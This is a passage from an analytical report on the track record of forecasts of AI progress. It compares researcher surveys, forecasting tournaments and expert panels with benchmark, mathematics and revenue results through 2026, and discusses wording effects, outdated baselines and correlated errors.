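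In a third method, respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level ability their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. Extending that rate in a straight line gave a median of 19 years until human-level ability, compared with 24 years from the direct question about tasks and 93 from the one about occupations.

Forecasts also depend on whether the survey asks for dates or probabilities, as they did for the Putnam in 2016. In that survey, researchers who were asked when AI would have a 50% chance of being able to group unfamiliar images said 2020, while those who were asked for the probability by 2026 said 50%. In 2023, people who named dates put human-level AI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Nobody knows which form gives better forecasts, so the published dates combine the two with equal weight.

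This limits the conclusions that any measured bias can support. The table gives the log errors that the 2023 forecasts would have if human-level AI, under both definitions, arrived in 2035 or in 2050.

| Question in 2023 | Forecast wait (years) | Log error if it arrives in 2035 | Log error if it arrives in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, asked for dates | 17 | −0.35 | +0.46 |
| Every task, asked for probabilities | 34 | −1.04 | −0.23 |
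| Every occupation, both forms combined | 93 | −2.05 | −1.24 |

If AI reaches that level in 2050, the same survey's forecast will have been too early, slightly too late or much too late, depending on the question. AI Impacts assigned the wordings at random, so the difference cannot come from asking different kinds of people. Switching from dates to probabilities changes the log error by 0.69. The average log error in the 2016 survey was +0.09 or −0.11, depending on the grading, so a change of wording could easily have reversed its sign.

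Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that analysts must also use judgement to fit a curve to each person's three answers and then to merge the curves. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, put the effect of framing at ten to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. They also note that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check calibration.

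This problem affects comparisons between surveys less, because any wording effect that stays constant cancels out. The 13-year change in the forecast date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is therefore better evidence about researchers' opinions than either forecast is about AI.

### A problem of Millennium Prize rank

In 2023 AI Impacts added a harder mathematical task. AI would have to solve one problem from a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, without further human input. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of the seven Millennium problems in 2000. The combined forecast for the task was 27 years, or 2050, the longest for any of the 39 tasks in that survey.

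AI Impacts asked again in December 2024. According to Todd, the median answer among more than 1,000 researchers was about 2054. If this figure and the earlier one were calculated the same way, the median date moved four years later in 14 months, so the expected wait grew.

AI did it in less than two years. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that in November Levent Alpöge used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem. The wait until November was about 7% of the forecast, a log error of −2.7.

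The task ruled out further human input, so a strict grader would want to know how much help AI had with each solution. But such help could hardly change the direction of the error, because the median forecast would be too early only if AI went another 27 years without solving any such problem unaided.

Few other people did better. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who expected it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 prediction "pure fantasy". Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding new ideas. The researchers' dates suggest they expected the same gap. In 2022 they put the Putnam, whose problems have known answers, five years away and publishable theorems 15 years away.

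The Putnam, the theorems and the Millennium problems all arrived within about a year, and the same advances in mathematical reasoning probably produced them. So they should not count as three separate pieces of evidence that researchers' forecasts are too slow.

### Alexander's case against shifting the forecasts

In June 2023, Alexander knew about the nine-to-nothing count but still advised readers not to move the dates. He thought forecasters had already allowed for their biases, and he worried that people would use uncertainty in both directions as an excuse to move the dates whichever way they preferred. His best guess was that AI able to do anything humans can do would arrive 10 to 40 years after 2023, with a wide margin on both sides.

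His claim about forecasters' care fits these surveys badly. In 2023 only 7.6% of respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to when human-level AI would arrive. Alexander himself argues that most had no settled opinion, which is why small changes of wording changed the answers so much. A reader who adjusts the respondents' answers is therefore not overruling hundreds of careful corrections for bias. That weakens the case against adjusting, but it gives no reason to move the dates earlier rather than later. Unsettled opinions are a better reason to widen the range.

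A reader who ignored the advice and halved every wait in the 2022 survey would have expected the 11 tasks with five-year medians that were still outstanding in June 2023 to be done around the start of 2025. Under the strict grading, AI missed that date for all 11, by about a year for the Putnam and by nearly two years so far for the other ten. The original date of mid-2027 was a year and a half too late for the Putnam and has not yet arrived for the other ten. Halving would have helped with the 5 km race, moving its date from 2032 to 2027. The lenient grading is more favorable to halving because it counts six of the 11 tasks as done, but it has no completion dates for five of those six.

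In June 2023, a reader who moved the 2022 survey's date for human-level AI earlier would have anticipated the researchers, who did the same four months later. The reader could have done this without suspecting any bias, because ChatGPT came out after the survey closed. Alexander's argument applies only to correcting forecasters' judgement, not to allowing for news they had not seen.

The Millennium forecast is the hardest case for him. Moving the date earlier was right, and almost no adjustment would have been too large. Halving the wait in December 2024 would have given about 2039, still 13 years too late. There was some evidence for a shift in mathematics, since DeepMind's AlphaProof had reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad that July, but much less for a shift in every field. Correcting the Millennium forecast would have meant dividing the wait by about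 15. Applied to the five years that researchers gave laundry folding in 2022, the same correction would have predicted a laundry-folding robot in clothes shops within four months.

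## Tournament forecasts of benchmark scores and the Mathematical Olympiad

Most of the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys had given their dates little thought, and nobody paid them for being right. Forecasting tournaments reward accuracy, and their questions tend to be about a benchmark score on a fixed day, which takes less judgement to grade than whether an AI can do a task like folding laundry. Two tournaments, from 2021 and 2022, show how people did under those conditions.

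### A contest on four benchmarks

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, launched the first contest in August 2021 on Hypermind, a platform where forecasters earn money for accurate probabilities. Entrants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize fund, with larger payouts for the later years. *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020-2022*, one entrant's review of their own forecasting, gives the number of forecasters as 146.

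The two benchmarks that matter most here are MATH and MMLU. MATH consists of competition problems that need a worked-out answer, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, from high school to postgraduate level. Steinhardt's group had released MATH, and in August 2021 the best model scored 6.9% on it. Steinhardt (2022) compared the first forecasts with the results in *AI forecasting one year in*.

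| Benchmark | Subject | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Exam questions | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

Three forecasts were too slow and one was too fast, a split that chance would easily produce (p = 0.63). The sizes of the errors are more informative. The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the crowd's 90% ranges, while the other two results fell in plausible parts of the forecasts. The crowd expected MATH scores to pass 50% around June 2025, about 45 months after the contest closed in September 2021. They passed it after nine months, a log error of −1.6.

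Google published the MATH result, from its Minerva model, on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts fell due. A day earlier the record was still about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The direction of the contest's most famous error therefore depended on one day. But the crowd had expected such a score to take years, so an earlier deadline would only have delayed the discovery of the error in its longer-term forecasts.

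Hypermind's software capped how wide a forecast could be, which may explain some of the failure on MMLU. Eli Lifland, one of the entrants, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider forecast from him would have included the MMLU result, but only about a 10% chance that it would have included the MATH result. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record and a particular interest in AI, which used software without a cap. Minerva's MATH score of 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026, so the group had thought there was about a three-in-four chance that AI would still score below that four years later.

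A commenter on Steinhardt's post argued that the forecasts should have been much wider because few people had yet tried to do well on MATH. On LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, scores had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. The commenter admitted to having the benefit of hindsight, but the argument supports a wider range on any new benchmark, whichever way earlier forecasts erred.

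Sarma and colleagues write that AI experts underestimated progress in this contest too. The evidence for the first year is anecdotal, because no group of experts had registered forecasts for 2022. Steinhardt had found the crowd's forecasts for MATH surprisingly optimistic, and recalled that someone had called the benchmark pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

### What changed in the second round

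In July 2022, when Minerva was already widely known, Steinhardt published personal forecasts for June 2023. The best MATH score by the deadline was 69.6%. GPT-4 set the MMLU record at 86.4%, according to Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset*.

In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) reported that the MATH result was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's July forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. Steinhardt had therefore expected slightly too much progress on MATH and too little on MMLU. The Metaculus community had expected a little more progress than Steinhardt on both, and did about as well or slightly better. Neither set of forecasts shows a consistent bias, but two results would be unlikely to reveal one.

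The Hypermind forecasters corrected only one of their two errors. On MATH, their new range was narrow and contained the result. On MMLU, their July median was 72.5%, less than five points above the existing record, and the result again fell far outside their range. They still had a month to revise before the round closed when Steinhardt pointed out publicly that combining two existing models would already give 74.2%. They seem to have learned that MATH scores could jump but not to have applied that lesson to MMLU's exam questions. One participant suspected that Hypermind's display of the current score drew less informed forecasters towards it, which would make forecasts too low whenever scores were rising.

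Sarma and colleagues conclude that machine learning researchers had become better calibrated by the second year. This is hard to establish because the first year's expert opinions came from hallway conversations, while the second year's were written forecasts, partly by different people. Steinhardt suggests that the effort of making a formal forecast helped, and that experts who volunteer one may be better forecasters than average.

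Steinhardt's written reasoning also contains two mistakes that offset each other, so the forecast was still good. He left out the gain from training future models on more data, which lowered the forecast, but he also raised it by overlooking the possibility that the next record-holder would be worse than Minerva in some respects, such as how much mathematical text it was trained on.

The result also depended on the contest's rules, which barred calculators. In August 2023, a paper reported that a version of GPT-4 that could run code scored 84.3% on MATH, above Steinhardt's median forecast of 80.7% for 2024. If the contest had allowed code and its deadline had been a few weeks later, Steinhardt's forecast for 2023 would have been too low on both benchmarks.

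### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much broader tournament from June to October 2022. The institute asked 169 superforecasters and experts on particular risks a total of 172 questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate. Participants made forecasts, tried to persuade those who disagreed, and forecast again. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved.

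Four of these questions concerned AI test results. Three were about the best scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a benchmark of questions about long texts, and the fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

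| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

These percentages measure how surprising a result was, but not whether forecasters expected a higher or lower score. Suppose a forecaster divides the possible scores into ten bands and gives each a 10% chance. Any result will have had a 10% chance, even one exactly at the forecaster's median. Another forecaster who gave the correct band 10% might have put the other 90% entirely below it, and so predicted progress that was too slow, or entirely above it, and so predicted progress that was too fast.

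The experts' median forecast for the 2024 MATH score was 80%, which was too low. They gave a 95% chance that the score would be no higher than 95%. The Metaculus question *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025* (Barnett, 2021) resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025, 14.8 percentage points above the experts' median and just below their upper limit. The score was probably lower earlier in 2024, so a midyear deadline would make the error smaller.

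The superforecasters' first forecasts were much further off. They gave a 95% chance that the MATH score for 2024 would be no higher than 55%, and AI passed that a year early. They had missed Minerva, which Google announced just as the first forecasts were due. The superforecasters raised their numbers in the second stage, and at least one participant cited Steinhardt's results as a warning not to underestimate progress. In August 2023, the Metaculus community still gave a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' new 95% limit, and a 50% chance that the MMLU score would exceed theirs for that benchmark. The chances were 15% and 30% for the experts' limits. All of these chances should have been about 5% if the limits were well placed.

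The Forecasting Research Institute says that the QuALITY score was higher than participants had anticipated. For the Olympiad, the direction of the error follows from the contest dates. At most three contests took place between the start of the tournament and July 2025, and someone who thought gold unlikely in 2025 had no reason to expect it sooner, so nearly all the remaining probability must have been on later years.

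### Four questions or one

Both groups forecast slower progress than occurred on all four questions. A sign test on four out of four would give only p = 0.125 even if the questions were independent, and they were not. Minerva and then GPT-4 drove progress on MATH, GPT-4 also set the MMLU record, and better language models helped with QuALITY. The Olympiad was less tied to the other questions because it demands full proofs, but it still drew on the same advances in mathematical reasoning. If the four errors had a correlation of 0.5, their effective sample size would be 1.6.

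Correlation also affects the comparison between the groups. Experts gave each outcome two to four times as much probability as superforecasters did. If the four questions were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, which would be strong evidence that they understood AI better. If the questions all measured the same thing, the right figure would be the typical ratio, about 3 to 1. The true figure is somewhere between, and probably nearer 3 to 1.

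We also can't count Steinhardt's contest as separate evidence, because it used two of the same benchmarks over much of the same period, and some people entered both contests. It does show a different pool of forecasters making the same error with longer deadlines.

The institute has since asked a new panel about harder mathematics. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, or about 4% a year if spread evenly over 15 years. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis about a year after the report came out, which suggests that the forecast was too slow. However, an early resolution could only have pointed that way, because the question could not resolve "no" before 2040.

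### Too slow on AI, too fast on climate technology

Participants in the same tournament erred in the opposite direction when they forecast the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity and the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture directly from the air.

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of green hydrogen, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
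| Carbon dioxide captured from air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Superforecasters expected 32 times as much carbon capture as there was, and experts expected 60 times as much. These errors are larger, as ratios, than those in any of the AI forecasts above.

General pessimism about technology cannot explain this. The superforecasters answered questions on both AI and climate, and a pessimist would have expected expensive hydrogen and very little carbon capture. The domain experts are less useful for this comparison because the AI and climate specialists were mostly different people.

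Caution about AI in particular fits the direction of the errors better, and it might explain why both superforecasters and experts expected AI progress to be slower than it was. But it isn't needed to explain the gap between the two groups. Superforecasters gave only a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, while experts gave 9%. Superforecasters also expected less progress than experts on hydrogen and carbon capture. They seem to have discounted specialists' optimism about both AI and climate technology, which made them less accurate than the specialists on AI and more accurate on climate.

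Another possibility, which the spending forecasts support, is that participants assumed ordinary rates of change. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares tournament forecasts with the assumptions in a model of AI progress by the research group Epoch. Superforecasters expected AI spending to grow by 6.4% to 11% a year, and experts expected 5.7% to 19.5%. Epoch assumed 34% to 91%. Over eight years, growth of 11% a year multiplies spending by 2.3, while even Epoch's lowest rate multiplies it by ten. Superforecasters also expected better algorithms to raise efficiency by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6 a year, compared with 1.6 to 4.5 in Epoch's model. Spending growth of 6% to 11% would be normal for a healthy industry, but not for one in a boom. Epoch's numbers are also assumptions, so the comparison helps explain participants' thinking but doesn't prove them wrong.

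Carbon capture does not fit that account. Unless the amount captured had fallen since 2022, the superforecasters' median implied at least a 32-fold increase in about two years, far faster than ordinary growth.

The errors in both fields could also arise without any overall bias. Forecasters who cannot tell which technologies will advance quickly and which will stall should predict something in between, so they will underestimate progress in the fastest and overestimate it in the slowest. The Forecasting Research Institute also singled out these results because they were surprising, which makes a large error in one direction or the other more likely. On this reading, participants failed to recognise AI as one of the fast cases. A reader would still have reason to move the next AI forecast earlier, but only while AI remains one.

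### Forecasters against simple rules

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants with two mechanical rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. Across all 38 questions, individual participants beat neither rule. They did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was still only weak evidence that the median forecast beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

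The rules did well because many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen, such as disasters. Predicting no change is hard to beat on a question about whether somebody will use a nuclear weapon next year.

On MATH, however, applying the no-change rule after Minerva would have given a forecast of 50.3% for 2024. The end-of-year score was 94.8%, so the forecast would have been about 45 points too low, three times the error of the experts' median. The overall result is therefore no reason to prefer the no-change rule for AI.

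Both groups expected too little growth, which makes the trend rule more appealing, but its forecasts depend on where the trend begins and ends. On 29 June 2022, the MATH record had barely moved since the previous August, and the trend pointed to about 7% a year later. The next day brought a new record of 50.3%, and a straight line from 6.9% through that score pointed to more than 100%. An S-shaped curve that levels off towards 100% would have given about 96%. The actual score in June 2023 was 69.6%, so the rule's forecast would have gone from far too low to far too high in one day. Steinhardt and the Metaculus community came much closer than any of these extrapolations. They considered how the score might rise further as well as how fast it had been rising.

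A trend could work better on measures that combine many systems and tests, because a single release affects them less. To use the trend as a fair comparison, the grader would have to choose the measure, starting date and type of curve before seeing the outcome.

### What the 2030 questions could add

The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. Some cover AI's effects outside tests, including labour force participation in rich countries, American spending on computer research and the share of American GDP from software and information services. If AI does better on benchmarks than forecast but the economic figures turn out as expected, the errors so far would be limited to test scores and would not extend to AI's wider effects. Other questions cover hydrogen and carbon capture again, and their results could show whether those technologies were only delayed by a few years.

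The 2030 results will also test forecasts made about eight years ahead, rather than two. So far, participants' short-run accuracy has barely correlated with their views on long-term risks, so it offers little guidance on whose longer forecasts to trust. But participants made all of these forecasts in 2022, before ChatGPT, so if their AI forecasts err in the same direction again, the errors would partly reflect the same surprise that caused the first ones.

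Some answers will be more informative than others. If Bostrom affirms by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, the evidence will favour the experts' forecast over the superforecasters' by 9 to 1. If he does not, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, because both groups thought that outcome very likely.

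## Short-range forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Unlike participants in the 2022 tournament, forecasters who answered from late 2024 onwards knew about ChatGPT and had seen two more years of progress. Many of their forecasts were for only a year or so ahead, so results are available for 2025 and partly for 2026.

### Forecasters who expected fast progress

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, an online publication about AI, asked 421 people how far AI would advance by the end of the year. Epoch AI reviewed the results with the survey's organisers. Most respondents came from AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, 17 years earlier than the combined forecast from AI Impacts' 2023 survey of researchers. If expecting human-level AI soon makes people overestimate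 short-run progress, these forecasts should have been too high.

| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast | Result, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems; 1 is a strong human solution) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
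| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median was too low on four of the five benchmarks and too high on one, so the sign test gives p = 0.375. Even five errors in the same direction would have given p = 0.06, so five benchmarks were too few to settle whether the forecasts were biased. Two of the four underestimates were also tiny. The FrontierMath result was 0.7 percentage points above the median, and the RE-Bench result was 0.03 above it, from a model tested on only five of the seven tasks. If both results had been just below the median, the forecasts would have been equally good, but three would have been too high and two too low.

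The sizes of the errors show no clear bias either. The ratio of each benchmark's actual gain over the year to the gain the median forecaster expected ranges from 0.56 for SWE-bench to 1.74 for Cybench. The geometric mean of these ratios is 1.08, so progress was on average about 8% greater than expected, and a t-test on their logarithms gives p = 0.7.

The largest errors came from assumptions about particular benchmarks. Some respondents thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on Cybench because skill at hacking would attract scrutiny. On SWE-bench, some expected scores to climb quickly to about 90%, where faulty questions would prevent further gains. Epoch AI found that models had collectively solved 87% of the problems, but no single model had solved more than 81%.

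The almost perfect FrontierMath forecast combined one group's underestimate with another's overestimate. In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the record from 2% to 24%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median forecast made afterwards was about 10% above it.

More than a third of respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges contained it. The match between 80% and 81% is partly luck, since everyone was forecasting the same five results, but there is no sign of general overconfidence.

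Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than other respondents did. Their average accuracy score was slightly worse, but chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.39).

Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the risks from its own models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. If those probabilities were right and the ratings were independent, all three would rise 12% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the respondents' probabilities were too low.

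### An outdated starting figure

Revenue was the clearest miss. Only 58% of the 80% ranges contained the result, and the median forecast was barely half of it. The figure is annualised, meaning a recent month's sales multiplied by 12. Some people may have forecast the lower total for the whole year instead, but of the 33 who explained their answers, only two clearly did so, while nine clearly meant annualised revenue.

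The survey showed respondents an outdated baseline of $4.7 billion for the companies' combined revenue, which used a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the baseline, and the same multiple of $6.4 billion would have been $21.8 billion. On a logarithmic scale, the outdated baseline accounts for about half the error in the median forecast.

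Better data might increase that share slightly. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the company's annualised revenue at roughly $6 billion in 2024, according to Fortune (2026), while Epoch AI used $5.5 billion. The result seems sound. Reuters' *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualized revenue, The Information reports* (2026) gives $21.4 billion for OpenAI at the end of 2025, and Anthropic had reached $9 billion, for a total of $30.4 billion without xAI.

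The rest of the error came from underestimating revenue growth. Many respondents assumed revenue would keep doubling or tripling each year, but it grew almost fivefold. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) notes that technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely grow by over 100% a year, so even a forecaster who expected AI companies to be exceptional could easily have guessed too low.

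Respondents overestimated public concern about technology by a factor of three. That error is weak evidence of what they expected from AI itself, and Epoch AI suspects that many simply picked a round number such as 1% or 2%.

### The expert panel's first results

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has regularly surveyed computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists since June 2025. It had 339 of these experts at the time of its first report. It also puts the same questions to about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. For most quantities, participants give a median forecast and the 25th and 75th percentiles, between which they think the result has a 50% chance of falling. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first surveys.

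The 2025 forecasts below come from Murphy and colleagues. The coding forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, and the task-length forecasts come from its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The revenue forecast and the result for work hours come from Todd, a LEAP member.

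| Outcome | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Experts 31%, public 27% | 40.7% |
| US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2025 | Experts 4% | 5.7% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33% |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 hours, public 3 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May |
| OpenAI and Anthropic annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

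The two questions for 2025 have final answers. Both were above the experts' medians but within their typical 50% ranges, which were 23% to 41% for FrontierMath and 2.5% to 6% for work hours. The FrontierMath result was above the public's range, which ended at 35%.

LEAP's experts underestimated the share of work hours that generative AI would assist in 2025, but they overestimated how fast that share would grow. LEAP had told them that the share was 2% in 2024. The researchers who made that estimate later revised it to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The experts expected the share to double, which put their forecast for 2025 slightly below the level it had probably already reached in 2024. It rose by about 40%, to 5.7%. If the experts had seen the 4.1% figure and still expected a doubling, they would have forecast 8.2%, well above the actual share.

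Even the revised number is imprecise. It comes from an online survey in which workers report their own use. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) describes the survey as quarterly and nationally representative of working-age adults. The new estimate for 2024 ran from 1.6% to 6.6% of hours, a range that includes both the experts' forecast and the result for 2025.

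The coding question rests on very few problems. LiveCodeBench Pro's hard set had 15, so the experts' forecast of 14% means about two solved problems, and the 33% that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored soon after the survey closed means five. A commenter on the institute's post pointed out that the four leading models had previously solved one problem each, but together had solved three different ones.

The question also counts the best score that any model achieves, even though the problems change over time, so a lucky result can raise the answer but an unlucky one can't lower it. A model that solves a fifth of such problems on average would solve at least five out of 15 about one time in six. Over four separate sets, it would do so at least once about half the time. Luck could therefore explain part of the gap between 14% and 33%, but it could hardly explain the 53%, or eight problems, that Todd gives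 as the best score by the end of 2025.

The research group METR measures the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete. A model's 80% time horizon is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked experts to forecast the longest such horizon by December, from a baseline of 1.5 hours. Their median forecast of 3.4 hours implied a doubling about every seven months, close to the pace since 2019. On 8 May, METR reported a horizon of just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the progress expected by December came within three weeks of the survey's opening.

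The experts also thought the horizon would not reach eight hours until 2030. Together, their two medians implied that growth would slow after 2026, with the horizon doubling little more than once in at least three years. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028, and the public by 2037.

### Whether the accounting method changes the result

In late summer 2026, OpenAI's annualised revenue was just over $40 billion, according to You and Bye, and Anthropic's was around $65 billion, according to Todd. This comparison needs checking because the two companies count sales differently. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) describes how the treatment of sales through cloud partners affects their totals.

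The total of about $105 billion was already above the superforecasters' forecast of $90 billion. A change of accounting method would have to cut Anthropic's figure by about 23% to bring the total below the forecast. Revenue could still fall before the end of December, and Epoch AI warns that its revenue data come mainly from media reports. But both companies were still growing quickly in August, so the forecast was probably too low under either accounting method.

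### Two panels, one benchmark

AI Digest's respondents and LEAP's members forecast the FrontierMath score for the end of 2025. The AI Digest median was 40%, the LEAP experts' was 31%, and the result was 40.7%. LEAP's experts were less accurate even though they answered about six months later and had more evidence. An unforeseeable jump in late 2025 would have left both medians well below the result, so the comparison seems to show that LEAP's experts were too sceptical.

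The two panels had seen different starting scores, however. AI Digest showed most of its respondents OpenAI's own figure of 24% for o3. LEAP used Epoch AI's tests, which put the record at 19% and o3's best score at about the same level. The AI Digest median implied a gain of 16 points over the year. Adding 16 points to 19% gives 35%, so more than half of the gap between the panels could come from the scores they were shown. LEAP's experts expected a gain of 12 points in about half a year, which is a faster monthly rate, so they were not more pessimistic about the pace of progress. The AI Digest respondents' starting score was too high by the standard used for the result, which offset their underestimate of the gain.

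Progress in 2026 looks much more like a surprise to everyone. According to Todd, the best FrontierMath score reached 94% in September. LEAP's experts had expected 55% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030. Measured from mid-2025, AI passed 75% in less than a quarter of the time they expected, a log error of −1.5 or lower. Forecasters with more optimistic views and later information also guessed too low. For example, in January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who came third out of 421 in the AI Digest survey, expected a score of about 80% by December.

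### One forecaster over two years

Cotra's record is useful because she graded it publicly on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. On the AI Digest questions, she overestimated progress on four of the five benchmarks. The exception was FrontierMath, where o3 made its jump about a week after she answered. The survey's median erred in the opposite direction, with four benchmarks too low and one too high. Both splits are based on the same five results and give p = 0.375. Cotra's high placing also shows that the direction of a person's errors reveals little about their accuracy.

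Cotra's worst forecast for 2025 was on revenue. She predicted $17 billion, and by her count the actual figure was $30.5 billion. She first blamed a misreading, because she had thought the question meant the year's total sales, which did come to about $17 billion. Then she realised that the misreading had made no difference, because she had got her forecast by multiplying the survey's outdated starting figure. She noticed that she had overestimated benchmark scores and underestimated how useful AI would be, which is the opposite of the usual complaint about forecasters.

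In January 2026, Cotra forecast that by December the best model would complete half of the software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. The record was then just under five hours. Seven weeks later, she called this forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR had measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after the previous record holder. She now expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

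In March, though, the measured horizon was still only half of her forecast, so the verdict rested on a new prediction. The measurement was also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even if the earlier record was exact, that interval is compatible with a doubling time anywhere from three weeks to 18 months. Cotra had firmer evidence from individual tasks. Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 tasks in METR's collection that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. She doubted that METR could write enough long tasks to measure the horizon through the rest of the year. If it can't, nobody will be able to grade the forecast precisely.

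Cotra also gave five tasks an 80% chance each and five harder tasks a 20% chance each, which implies an expected total of five successes by the end of 2026. In August, Planned Obsolescence reported on all ten.

| Area | Task given an 80% chance | Status in August | Task given a 20% chance | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
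| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a festival-quality short film | Not done |
| Making games | Create a passable visual novel | Probably done | Create an excellent long text game or visual novel | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Disputed |

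AI had clearly managed two of the ten tasks, or four under generous grading. Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Mathematics was well ahead of schedule, games were somewhat ahead, and logistics and video were roughly on schedule.

That estimate is an impression, and the final count may not support it. If AI also manages the birthday party and both films by the end of December, there will be seven successes against an expected five, giving p = 0.11 if the tasks were independent. Cotra adds that she picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI too. Grading was difficult even with help from two AI models. According to one of them, Fable, an AI had probably organised a children's party somewhere without anyone documenting it.

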